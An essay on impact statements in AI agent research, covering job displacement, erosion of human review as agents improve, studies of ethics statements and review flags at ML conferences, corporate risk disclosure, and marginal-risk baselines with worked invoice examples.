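If a clerk takes 12 minutes to process an invoice and 2 minutes to check one that an agent has closed, 1,000 invoices take 200 hours without the agent. An agent that closes 60 percent of them reduces the clerk's work to 100 hours, and one that closes 75 percent reduces it to 75 hours. If the second agent becomes so reliable that the clerk stops checking, 50 hours remain.

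As long as checking is quicker than processing, every increase in q reduces T. A researcher who worries about wrong payments has good reason to make the agent more reliable, but the same improvement takes work away from the clerk.

The usual safeguards, such as sandboxes, permissions and logs, limit what a faulty agent can do but have little effect on how many clerks the firm needs. Human approval is a partial exception, because somebody has to do the approving. In the example, approval takes 25 of the clerk's 75 hours, so the firm will be tempted to drop it.

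Automation can erode skill in a similar way. The clerk now processes 250 difficult invoices a month by hand and only glances at the other 750. Someone with twenty years' experience may manage this well, but a new clerk may never process enough ordinary invoices to notice when one is odd. Because a checker's job is to notice odd invoices, a successful agent could gradually weaken the oversight meant to keep it safe.

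The formula leaves out a lot. The firm might take on more customers, so that N rises, or give the clerk more interesting work. Labour-market data is needed to show whether people actually lose jobs this way. But an impact statement concerns what may happen, and authors who list higher productivity as a benefit are already making the same kind of prediction.

One objection is that less work isn't necessarily a harm. Few people enjoy comparing invoices with delivery notes, and the savings may reach customers or other employees. A fair description of the effect would include these benefits, but they don't justify leaving the effect out, because a clerk who loses half a month's pay doesn't automatically share in the savings.

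A more difficult objection is that the argument would apply to most improvements in software. Spreadsheets and email also saved labour, and if every such improvement needed a discussion of jobs, the discussion would soon become a formality. The best reply is that papers differ in what they measure. A faster way of multiplying matrices may save labour somewhere, but its inventors report speed. Many agent researchers report how many office tasks their system completes alone, which is very close to reporting the labour it saves. The argument applies strongly to those papers and only weakly to a method tested on trivia questions.

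### Displacement and lost skill in impact statements

An author who accepts all this could write only that agents may displace workers, which might be as generic as the claim it replaces. A fair test is whether the sentence would fit unchanged in another agent paper.

Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) fail this test in *WorkArena++*, although they had plenty to say. Their benchmark has 682 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to manage internal work. An agent might have to set up an account and order a laptop for a new employee, restock items that are running low, or redistribute work among colleagues. In half of the tasks the agent receives the steps in a message, and in the other half it gets a ticket, as an employee would, and may have to look up the company's instructions.

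Agents did very poorly on these tasks in 2024. On a sample of them, GPT-4o completed about 2 percent of those with explicit steps and none of those with tickets. People completed 93.9 percent of both kinds, although most of them hardly knew the software and had half an hour to learn it.

Boisvert and colleagues nevertheless considered what would happen if agents improved. They wrote that advanced agents "may lead to job displacement" and that relying on them could erode people's skills and decision-making over time. To their credit, they raised the loss of skills, which few agent papers mention, but their wording would fit any other agent paper equally well.

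In the introduction to their benchmark, Boisvert and colleagues imagine agents taking over tedious tasks so that people can concentrate on complex, skilled work. Yet the largest group of tasks in the benchmark tests decisions based on data, such as choosing investments within a budget, and another group includes planning that managers commonly do. The benchmark therefore measures progress on some of the work that they would leave to people. As researchers at the company that makes the software, they were well placed to point this out and to say who does these tasks now.

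*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has a more useful statement, mainly because it also discusses errors. The benchmark contains 321 spreadsheet tasks from business and finance, which on average involve about 12 worksheets and changes to almost 600 cells. The statement says that automating financial tasks "may raise concerns about workforce displacement", which is even vaguer than the sentence in *WorkArena++*. It also warns that people who rely on agents without enough oversight could miss errors in financial models. In response to this risk, it cites the benchmark's own result. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved 34.89 percent accuracy overall, which should discourage firms from deploying agents too early.

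Nobody else could have supplied that number, and the detailed results strengthen the warning. On financial models, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in 89.69 percent of the required cells correctly, but it completed the whole workbook correctly in only 34 percent of tasks. It succeeded in 12 percent of tasks that required finding and repairing errors in an existing workbook. An agent like this can produce a workbook that looks finished but is wrong, and it would be little help in finding the mistake. In one case it wrote standard formulas, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding, but pointed them at the wrong rows.

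A low score is a much weaker answer to concerns about job displacement. It gives a firm a reason to delay automating, and the benchmark is meant to help researchers raise that score. Anthropic has already released newer models than the one tested. If reliability improves, as hoped in the impact statement, the risk of undetected errors should fall and the concern about jobs will become more pressing.

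### Benchmarks as evidence about replacement

Another concern is how employers will use the results. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, warn that someone could misuse their dataset as evidence that agents are ready to replace workers. They advise strongly against using it to decide whether an AI system can replace people, make professional judgements or work without oversight in high-stakes settings.

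Li and colleagues argue that other workplace benchmarks choose tasks for their economic value, which makes for "a replacement story". They based JobBench on what workers want automated, using a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their job. They chose 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 on a five-point scale, and built 130 tasks from duties that workers wanted to hand over. Reporters, for example, most wanted help with checking facts against reference materials. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 45.9 percent on the main set of tasks.

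Asking workers what they want is better than asking only what their work costs, but it doesn't ensure that agents will help workers instead of replacing them. A reporter who wants to spend less time checking facts isn't asking for a smaller newsroom, but the editor decides what happens to the time saved. Li and colleagues also ranked occupations by total wages, so the tasks they chose are attractive to employers as well as to workers. One of the 35 occupations is data entry keyer, and people in that job may not have much left to do once an agent takes over the duties they don't want.

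JobBench measures only whether an agent can do a task. Li and colleagues suggest that it can help track whether better agents are making people more productive or increasing the pressure to replace them, but its score can't distinguish between these outcomes. An agent that scores 90 percent could free up a reporter's afternoon or put the reporter out of work.

Their warning about misuse still passes the test because it concerns a specific dataset and mistake, and a manager can learn from it what not to conclude from the leaderboard. They could have gone further by using evidence from their own paper. They classified about 2,900 research papers and 2,100 start-ups by occupation, and found that start-ups focused relatively more than researchers on customer service representatives and financial managers. This is a rough measure of where companies hope to sell agents, and readers would have learned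 more from it about who might be affected than they do from the general discussion of replacement.

### An early warning

*Agent in a Bottle* proposes the most ambitious of these ideas, which is to use its benchmark as an early warning meant to give people time to start retraining or support programmes. Other papers could do the same only if they had a similar benchmark.

The results show why the idea is attractive. The benchmark gives an agent millions of similar items and a budget far too small to send each one to a large model, so the agent has to build something cheaper, such as a program or a small trained model. In one task, it had to judge how well 2.62 million products matched shoppers' searches. Claude Opus 5 built a solution that cost about $26, while running Opus 5 on every item would have cost an estimated $17,273. The solution scored 0.499 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared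 with 0.609 for Opus 5 itself. In another task, extracting details from product listings, the solution Opus 5 built kept more than 95 percent of the full model's score at about 1/889 of the cost.

Such successes were unusual. The study ran ten models twice on each of three tasks, and 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model could do when it handled items one at a time. A simple fixed procedure for training a small model beat 31 of them. A warning system based on these figures would not yet give a strong warning.

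The benchmark also may not measure the right thing, because it compares cheap solutions with large models and not with people. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each of the 2.62 million products and earned 15 dollars an hour, the whole job would take about 7,300 hours and cost about 109,000 dollars. The large model already costs less than a sixth of that, so a firm satisfied with its quality would have little reason to wait for the 26-dollar version. In this case, quality probably protects more jobs than cost does. Falling costs would matter more for work where a large model costs nearly as much as a person. To serve as a warning about displacement, the benchmark would need to include how well people do the same work and what they are paid.

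Even so, readers can argue with this statement in a way they can't with "may displace workers", because it makes a claim about what to measure, and someone could improve the measurement.

All four of these papers introduce benchmarks, which is probably not a coincidence. People who build a benchmark have to choose tasks, and if they take them from real jobs, they know who does that work. Researchers who propose a general method, such as Huang and colleagues or Kumar and colleagues, often don't know whose work it could do. But many methods papers report results on workplace benchmarks, so the researchers can use what the benchmark's designers already know. If a new method helps agents set up accounts for new employees in *WorkArena++*, the researchers can say that IT staff do this work now and report how much of it the agent finished without them.

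## The case that a statement in each paper is the wrong instrument

Some critics doubt that much would change if agent researchers took this advice and named the people whose work their methods could do. They argue that authors write these statements late, when the research is finished, and gain little by being frank. If so, the problem is relying on a statement in each paper, and better wording won't fix it. A good deal of evidence supports this view, although much of it predates today's LLM agents.

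### What authors wrote when they had to

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) has the largest collection of impact statements. It covers all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020, the only year the conference required a separate impact statement in every paper. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

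NeurIPS had told authors they could declare the section not applicable if their work was very theoretical or general. Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 papers, about 10 percent, that opted out this way. The rate was 25 percent in theory and 2 percent in applications. To get these counts, they read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and assumed that anyone who wrote more had made an attempt.

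They found 74 of these hard to classify. In one example, the authors expected no impacts beyond those "well understood by now". This is an early common-risk claim, and even close readers weren't sure whether it was an impact statement or a way of declining to write one.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to check whether statements favoured positive impacts over negative ones. The average statement contained 4.6 words similar in meaning to "positive" and 3.6 similar to "negative", and about twice as many words for strengths as for limitations. They call this a crude proxy, since an author who mentions hospitals may intend a benefit without using any positive word.

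A closer reading supports the same conclusion, though. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements in random order and sorted their contents into themes. Some statements left out harms, and others put a single caveat after a list of benefits.

Efficiency came up in 30 percent of the 300 statements, bias in 24 percent and privacy in 19 percent. Labour came up in only 19 statements (6.3 percent), and that theme included productivity gains as well as lost jobs. Efficiency usually meant less computing time, so the figures for efficiency and labour aren't quite comparable. Still, the researchers wrote about saving resources far more often than about the people whose time might be saved.

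A few of the 19 were specific. One included a warning that would not fit unchanged in another paper. The team's algorithm could plan for thousands of cases at once, far more than a person could manage, and they said health programmes might use it to send automated calls and texts, and so displace community health workers.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also found a defence that agent researchers would later use. A paper on reconstructing human bodies from images argued that its method improved existing capabilities but did "not introduce a radical new capability", and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier.

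In a small survey that both studies cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement. Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives more than the researchers. Authors had to include a section, but it didn't have to meet any standard, and writing it took time away from their experiments.

These findings date from a time when official guidance was thin, authors had no earlier examples to follow, and hardly anyone was working on LLM agents. They are a fair guide to what authors do when a conference requires a statement without being strict about its content, but they can't show how agent researchers write today.

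### When NeurIPS made the discussion optional

The next year's papers are also old, but they bear more directly on the common-risk claim. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the papers of NeurIPS 2021, when authors no longer had to write a statement. They found that 768 papers, about a third, discussed societal impact somewhere, and they read a random sample of 231 of these discussions.

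Authors often attributed the danger to the people using their method. They wrote about malicious users in 33 of the statements, and in 41 about people applying the method where it didn't belong. They proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26, and had carried one out in five.

Liu and colleagues describe the common-risk claim as a common argument, though they don't count how often it occurs. An author making this claim presents the paper as one member of a larger class and attributes any problems to the class. One paper on clustering, which means sorting data into groups, said that clustering in general had issues with fairness and privacy, and that its own research should add nothing to the known issues. Liu and colleagues think such claims defend the paper and also excuse its authors from trying to reduce the harm, because no single paper can repair a field.

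The same study covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers, and the reviewers disagreed about this argument. In 14 reviews, they treated a problem as belonging to the wider field. One reviewer let a paper on image generation through for this reason, since the possible misuse didn't seem "particularly unique" to that kind of model. Another reviewer of image generation work thought the issues came entirely from the general topic, but added that a paper which advances the state of the art "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem". Huang and colleagues, by contrast, used the word "inherited" to explain why they had nothing to discuss.

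Another reviewer was unimpressed when authors admitted that their method needed a lot of data but replied, in effect, that every other method did too. The reviewer called the admission an important first step that did not address the core issue.

So the common-risk claim has sometimes satisfied the specialists who assess it and sometimes not. The sample is skewed because it includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review, while the reviews of 215 rejected papers are not public. Reviewers may well have been harsher on the rejected papers.

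Liu and colleagues recommend that authors state whether a harm is specific to their paper or general to the field, and begin with the specific ones. They also want authors to consider what well-intentioned users might do, not only criminals. In agent papers, that advice would lead authors fairly directly to discuss job displacement, since a firm that automates its invoices means no harm.

### Music papers and a forgotten template

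More recent evidence comes from AI music, where researchers can easily picture the people whose work is at stake. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of 133 papers, 37 used the page, and their statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020.

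Barnett and colleagues judged that 29 of the 37 statements engaged with the ethical implications of the work. In most of the others, the authors noted only that an ethics board had approved their study. Eight of the 29 raised labour displacement, the second most commonly raised harm after copyright infringement.

Eight out of all 133 papers is 6 percent, about the same as the 19 out of 300 at NeurIPS in 2020. The result looks far better if the eight are counted out of 29 instead. The two studies defined their categories differently, so the match is partly luck. Even so, making the page optional may have done little more than let uninterested authors write nothing.

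A set of 25 prominent music AI papers from this decade did better. Only 13 had any ethics statement, but seven of those discussed labour or economic effects, more than discussed any other topic. Someone shortening an agent's tool calls can overlook the effect on clerks more easily than someone building a music generator can overlook the effect on musicians.

A second music conference, on new interfaces for musical expression, requires the statement. Barnett and colleagues found one in 49 of the 50 relevant papers from 2024 and 2025. The conference's guidelines mention funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, and many authors wrote one paragraph on only those subjects. Authors evidently write about what the guidelines mention. If so, one reason so few agent papers discuss employment is probably that the NeurIPS list of concerns omits it, and adding it would be easy.

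Barnett and colleagues want conferences to require the extra page and to show authors good examples, and they offer their own statement as one. They also want NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist, which they call long and tedious. They think it teaches researchers that ethics is a kind of bureaucracy.

*Tool-Genesis*, the benchmark for tool-making agents, has the ICML instructions where its impact statement should be. This is a strong illustration of the case against requiring a statement in each paper. But the paper is a preprint dated March 2026, so the leftover text doesn't show that any reviewer let it through, and one forgotten template proves little about a whole field.

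This is still a pity, because the researchers found that even strong models often made small mistakes when they built a tool in one attempt, and that these mistakes grew into much larger failures once an agent relied on the tool. A firm considering whether to let an agent write its own payment software would want to know that.

### Do ethics flags change the research?

Better prompts and examples might fix bad statements, but a more serious objection is that ethics comments at the review stage don't change the research, however well written they are. The best evidence on this concerns ethics flags. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to flagged papers after a conference rejected them.

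They used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a third large machine-learning conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They found that reviewers had flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected.

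Nishi and colleagues then tried to find out where those papers went. Authors often change the title, the abstract or the list of co-authors before submitting again, so an exact search would miss many. The team therefore searched OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research, for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and important terms from the abstract. They found 6,618 candidates and kept the 601 best matches. They then read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 as later versions of the same project.

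For each of the 446, they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned the pair to one of five categories. "Methods" here covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design, and "procedures" covers matters such as consent, data access and oversight.

| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
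| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 370 cases, or 83 percent, the authors therefore did not change the research itself. In the other 76, they took steps such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests or obtaining approval from an ethics board.

Nishi and colleagues then read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some of these concessions were missing from the next version. This makes it seem less encouraging that, as Liu and colleagues found, authors who replied to an ethics reviewer at NeurIPS 2021 were always open to at least some of the suggestions. Most of those authors, however, had an accepted paper to finish, which gave them a reason to keep their promises that rejected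 authors don't have.

Usually only one of three to five reviewers mentioned ethics. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6, while the reviewers who hadn't mentioned ethics gave it a 4 or 5. The authors could reasonably have concluded that their paper wasn't rejected because of ethics.

Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 researchers to talk about their revisions, and three accepted. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers" and had mainly added tables and metrics. Another compared review to a coin flip and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. The third called it "an editorial process" and had cut the disputed material, but had also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation.

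### How much carries over to impact statements

The 83 percent figure should be read with some care, even as a finding about flags. Nishi and colleagues point out that they could not see projects abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. They confirmed later versions for only about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Because their search favoured similar titles and abstracts, projects that had changed a lot were probably harder to find. Both problems would make ethics review look weaker than it is.

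Some of the 76 improvements may have had nothing to do with the flag, since teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. Some flags are also mistaken, and in those cases the authors were right to change nothing. Three interviews can suggest why researchers behave like this, but they are too few to show how common the attitude is.

The figure doesn't carry over to impact statements, because a statement consists of words. If a reviewer objects that a dataset exposes people's medical records, adding a paragraph about privacy doesn't fix the problem. But a new paragraph is all that's needed when the objection is that a paper on an invoice agent never mentions clerks, and Nishi and colleagues would have recorded it as a change of wording.

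The point about timing does carry over, because the agent already works and the results are in by the submission deadline. If a reviewer's explicit objection rarely alters a project at that stage, a paragraph that nobody has challenged is unlikely to. Writing about displacement in a statement at the end of the paper will therefore probably do little to lead researchers to build different agents.

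Reviewers do have some power while a decision is pending. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers at NeurIPS 2020 had strong technical reviews and an ethics flag. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic data. So authors will make changes when acceptance depends on it, but these were 13 of more than 9,000 submissions.

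Nishi and colleagues propose extending that power to rejected papers that are resubmitted elsewhere. Authors would confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags, and an independent ethics reviewer would assess the concern without passing the old verdict to the other reviewers. This seems sensible for concerns about privacy or consent. It would do little about automation, because neither NeurIPS nor ICML gives reviewers much reason to flag a paper for its effect on jobs, so authors would seldom have such a flag to report.

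### What a statement could still achieve

An impact statement that changes nothing in its paper may still be useful to other people. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that impact statements would help people anticipate harms, since researchers learn the technical limits of their own work early. Regulators, companies and other scientists could then act on the information. Researchers might also become more thoughtful, and a large set of statements could show where a field agrees or disagrees about its risks. The study of ICLR flags tests only whether authors acted, which is a small part of these hoped-for benefits.

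For agent papers, anticipation is the most convincing of these benefits. For instance, nobody deploying Huang and colleagues' method could have guessed that aggressive compression might break its search queries. But their warning is in the technical part of the paper, where an engineer would find it but a manager probably wouldn't.

Researchers have already learned about the field from impact statements, as was hoped. NeurIPS collected so many in 2020 that Nanayakkara and colleagues could see, slightly embarrassingly for the field, how seldom its authors thought about labour.

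The evidence on whether authors think carefully about the impact of their work is mixed. Three quarters of the theory papers in 2020 included some discussion of impact, even though NeurIPS had told their authors that they could skip it. The team behind GPT-3 included people whose main contribution was to analyse misuse, fairness and energy use. But most authors spent an hour or two on their statements, which suggests that many wrote them without reflecting.

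Prunkl and colleagues worried that impact statements might create a false sense of security, or give the impression that technical researchers are the best judges of their own work's consequences. Their remedies included prizes for good statements, clearer guidance and encouragement to cite other people's statements. They also warned that very prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate, while too little guidance could produce poor statements. ICML provides ready-made text, which is itself boilerplate.

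### Citing the critics

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman, who had helped analyse the 2020 statements, proposed instead that authors discuss impacts in the related-work section. They would cite critical research there and add their own thoughts only where it left a gap.

There were several reasons for this. Critics have less incentive than authors to write the bare minimum. Authors know what happens when they leave out a relevant citation, but find it unclear how impact statements are assessed. Most machine-learning researchers have little training in social questions but are used to summarising other people's papers. Researchers also often write the related-work section early, so a few might notice a problem in time to act on it.

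An agent paper written in this way might cite Chan and colleagues on the harms of more agentic systems and then say whether the new method lets an agent act more directly or with fewer instructions. An author who described a harm as "already widely studied", as Kumar and colleagues did, would have to cite the studies. Readers could then check whether those studies had found a solution or had only identified the problem.

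Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes that authors are uniquely placed to see the harms of their own work. Hullman partly agreed, but thought it contradictory to believe both that understanding these consequences takes careful thought and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

One reader of the proposal expected it to make matters worse. If every paper needed a critical citation, authors would pick one at the deadline and copy it from paper to paper, whether or not it was any good. Researchers would rush to write the standard critique of each popular method, and once established, an old and mistaken critique would crowd out better ones. The reader argued that empty statements only waste time.

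Hullman replied that researchers doing low-risk work could presumably still leave the subject out, and doubted that moving the discussion would have such dramatic effects. Hullman saw little value in current statements and wasn't defending the requirement itself, but assumed that conferences would keep asking for them.

The objection is strong against a rule for every paper. Agent researchers already repeat one another's advice about sandboxes and human approval without being required to, and a compulsory citation would give them one more thing to copy. The objection is weaker against a rule that applies only to authors who make the common-risk claim. They are asserting that other people have dealt with the risk, so it seems fair to ask them to name those people.

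The same exchange includes a suggestion for testing whether statements have any effect. NeurIPS could let a random half of its papers omit them and compare the two halves a year later. This would be easy to organise, though somebody would have to decide what to compare. Citations and corrections are simple to count, but a statement's effect on how a firm deploys an agent is hard to measure.

### Asking earlier

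If the main weakness of impact statements is that they come late, conferences or others could ask for them sooner. Nishi and colleagues suggest requiring authors to complete an early ethics submission before they can submit the full paper. Barnett and colleagues would collect the statement with the abstract, a week before the deadline. The statement might then be less rushed, but most of the experiments would already be done.

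Prunkl and colleagues compare conferences with ethics boards and funding bodies, which both act before the research is done. Ethics boards approve studies that involve human subjects, but they concentrate on those subjects. A board would therefore protect volunteers who tested the invoice agent but ignore the clerks who might later work beside it. Funding bodies consider wider effects, but their application forms tend to emphasise benefits.

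Asking researchers about risks early isn't enough by itself, either. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscience researchers to list environmental, health, societal and other risks in their grant applications. Few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

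An early review of agent research would be most useful if it led researchers to measure something, such as how often a person has to step in and for how long. Recording this during the experiments takes little extra work, but if a reviewer first raises the question afterwards, the team would have to run them again. With figures like these, an author could describe the effect on oversight and working time without much speculation. However, an early round would add to the work of reviewing. ICLR's reviewers raised 1,100 flags in 2026 without one, and nobody has shown where the extra ethics reviewers would come from.

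### Whether anyone else does the job

If a conference paper is the wrong place to discuss automation, the right place is presumably closer to deployment. Agent researchers often make this argument when they leave risks to the deployer. The argument would be good if the companies that sell and deploy agents were discussing those risks in public.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, including chat assistants, agents that operate web browsers, and platforms on which firms build agents for office work. Eight of the entries for each agent concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries.

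The office platforms had the largest share of empty entries, at 66 percent, compared with 44 percent for chat assistants. These office platforms are the products most likely to handle the clerk's invoices.

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, a developer's report on how it tested a system and what it found. Other developers relied on documents about the underlying model. In effect, they chose the same comparison as Huang and colleagues, with the same omission, since testing the model alone doesn't show what happens once it has tools and permission to act.

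HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, shows how two parties can both fail to take responsibility. HubSpot supplies the agent, and the customer decides which actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model, so each has a decent reason to regard the other as responsible for the result. An academic author can have a similar reason to regard someone else as responsible.

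Staufer and colleagues searched only public sources, so some developers may have run careful tests without publishing the results. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies offered substantive comments. The index also reflects a single point in time, and companies have released many agents since.

Listed companies have a stronger reason to be open. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether this leads companies to disclose harms. They took 1,901 incidents in which an AI system had harmed someone and a company involved had made filings both before and after, and checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk.

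In half of the incidents, the company mentioned the relevant risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Employment fell in between, in a group of risk types for which companies missed 55 to 64 percent of incidents.

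Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to who bears the cost of an incident. A car that crashes can cost its manufacturer a great deal, while a harm spread across the public may cost the company nothing. This explanation is plausible, but it remains an interpretation because they observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

In their data, companies that had provided the AI system had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58 percent of incidents, compared with 24 percent for companies that had only deployed somebody else's system. This is awkward for agent researchers, who assign the job of thinking about risk to deployers.

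Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in a filing fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For the group that includes employment, it fell from 76 percent before 2024 to 30 percent since. But the standard is lenient, because a general sentence about a type of risk counts as coverage. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise an existing warning so that it referred to the technology, product or harm involved, and companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

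This kind of disclosure is especially poorly suited to displacement. Incident databases depend on news reports, and a clerk whose hours shrink because an agent works well is unlikely to make the news. A company could describe the same event in its filings as a saving, and investors may welcome the smaller wage bill.

For this reason, the remedy that Allmendinger and colleagues prefer would help with only some harms. They want public authorities to hold companies to account, for instance through fines, so that harm to other people becomes a financial risk that companies must disclose. That could work for an agent that leaks personal data or pays the wrong supplier. It would do little for the clerk, because a firm usually breaks no law when it buys better software and then needs fewer people. An author's sentence about whose work an agent can do is a weak instrument, but product documents and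 securities filings cannot yet reliably replace it for this kind of harm.

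## Can one paper enlarge a risk that all agents share?

A method that gives agents no new abilities can still lead to more wrong payments, if firms hand invoices to agents faster than the method reduces mistakes. The claim that all agents share the same risks is usually about kinds of risk, so it doesn't rule out such an increase. To rule it out, an author would have to compare the world with the paper to one without it, and people can reasonably disagree about what the second would look like.

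### The world without the paper

In symbols, a paper's added risk is

A = E[H | paper] − E[H | no paper],

where H is the harm over some fixed period and E[H] is its average over the ways things might turn out. The second term is the baseline.

The best-known method for estimating such a difference comes from a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined claims that these models help people do harm. One earlier study had shown, for example, that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information is on the internet, so the finding alone doesn't show that the models add any danger. What matters is marginal risk, the extra risk compared with older technology,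 closed models or some other reference point. They propose six steps for assessing it, which carry over to the invoice agent fairly easily:

| Step | Scam emails and open models | Wrong payments and the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would send the emails, and with what resources | Which payments could go wrong, and how |
| Existing risk | Scams that people already write without the model | Mistakes by the clerk or the old agent |
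| Existing defences | Spam filters | The clerk's check, the bank's second signature |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Whether more scams get through | Whether more wrong payments leave the bank |
| Ease of defending against new risk | Better filters | A limit on payments without approval |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | How quickly models and scammers improve | How many invoices firms hand over, and who checks them |

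The method can count against a technology as well as for it. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities, where attackers already had automated tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some of the method's steps incomplete. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against a baseline.

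Kapoor and colleagues studied deliberate misuse, where attackers and defenders are different people and a better scam doesn't make a spam filter check messages less thoroughly. But when an agent handles payments, the main defence against a wrong payment is the clerk's attention, which a better agent may reduce. An author who treats existing defences as fixed will therefore tend to underestimate the added risk.

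The choice of baseline can change the answer even more. A method's whole effect counts if nobody else would ever have found it, but that is rarely plausible in a field as crowded as agent research. *RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by linking different attempts at the same task, so that a useful step earns credit even in an attempt that later failed. With a small model, this method succeeded on 75.5 percent of simulated household tasks, compared with 64.6 percent for the best rival method. The paper also cites GraphGPO, concurrent work by another group that links attempts for the same purpose. A good part of the gain would probably have arrived without *RewardFlow*.

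If another group would soon have published an equally good method, a paper adds risk mostly in the months before that group would have published. Suppose the paper's method causes 50 extra wrong payments a month across all its users, and the other group would have published four months later. The paper then adds 200 wrong payments in total. If no other group were working on such a method, the paper would add 50 a month for as long as people used it.

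A third possible baseline is a closed product that already does the same job. The paper adds nothing for firms that would have bought the product, but it makes a difference to firms that couldn't afford it or couldn't send their invoices to an outside company. The seller can also change or withdraw its product after an accident, while nobody can recall a published method. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about downloaded weights, but they warn that the safeguards on closed models can fail too.

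### When everyone compares with the last paper

Existing agents are the fairest baseline for judging a single paper, but a poor one for judging a long series of papers. If twenty successive papers each raise the number of uncaught errors by 5 percent, every author can truthfully report a small increase, yet the total grows to about 2.7 times its original level (1.05²⁰). *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem among AI developers, whose models may each look safe compared with the previous one while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

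Developers have written such comparisons into their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company relax its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents tend to increase with the number of users, so a second careless product adds harm even when the first is already on sale. The same applies to agents, since a wrong payment at one firm doesn't prevent one at another.

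A percentage can also make a common risk look smaller than it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks. The more agents share a risk, the more harm a small percentage increase does, so authors who call a risk common give readers a reason to care about even a slight rise.

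An author could address much of this by reporting how an agent compares with both the best existing agent and those available at a fixed date, such as the start of 2023. The second comparison would show how far the field had advanced while each paper reported small gains.

### A worked example

The number of errors that get past review is roughly

U = D × e × m,

where D is the number of tasks people delegate, e is the share in which the agent makes an error, and m is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

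| | Tasks delegated | Error rate | Missed in review | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Better agent, same delegation and review | 1,000 | 4% | 10% | 4 |
| Better agent, looser review | 1,000 | 4% | 30% | 12 |
| Better agent, more delegation | 5,000 | 4% | 10% | 20 |
| Better agent, more delegation and looser review | 5,000 | 4% | 30% | 60 |

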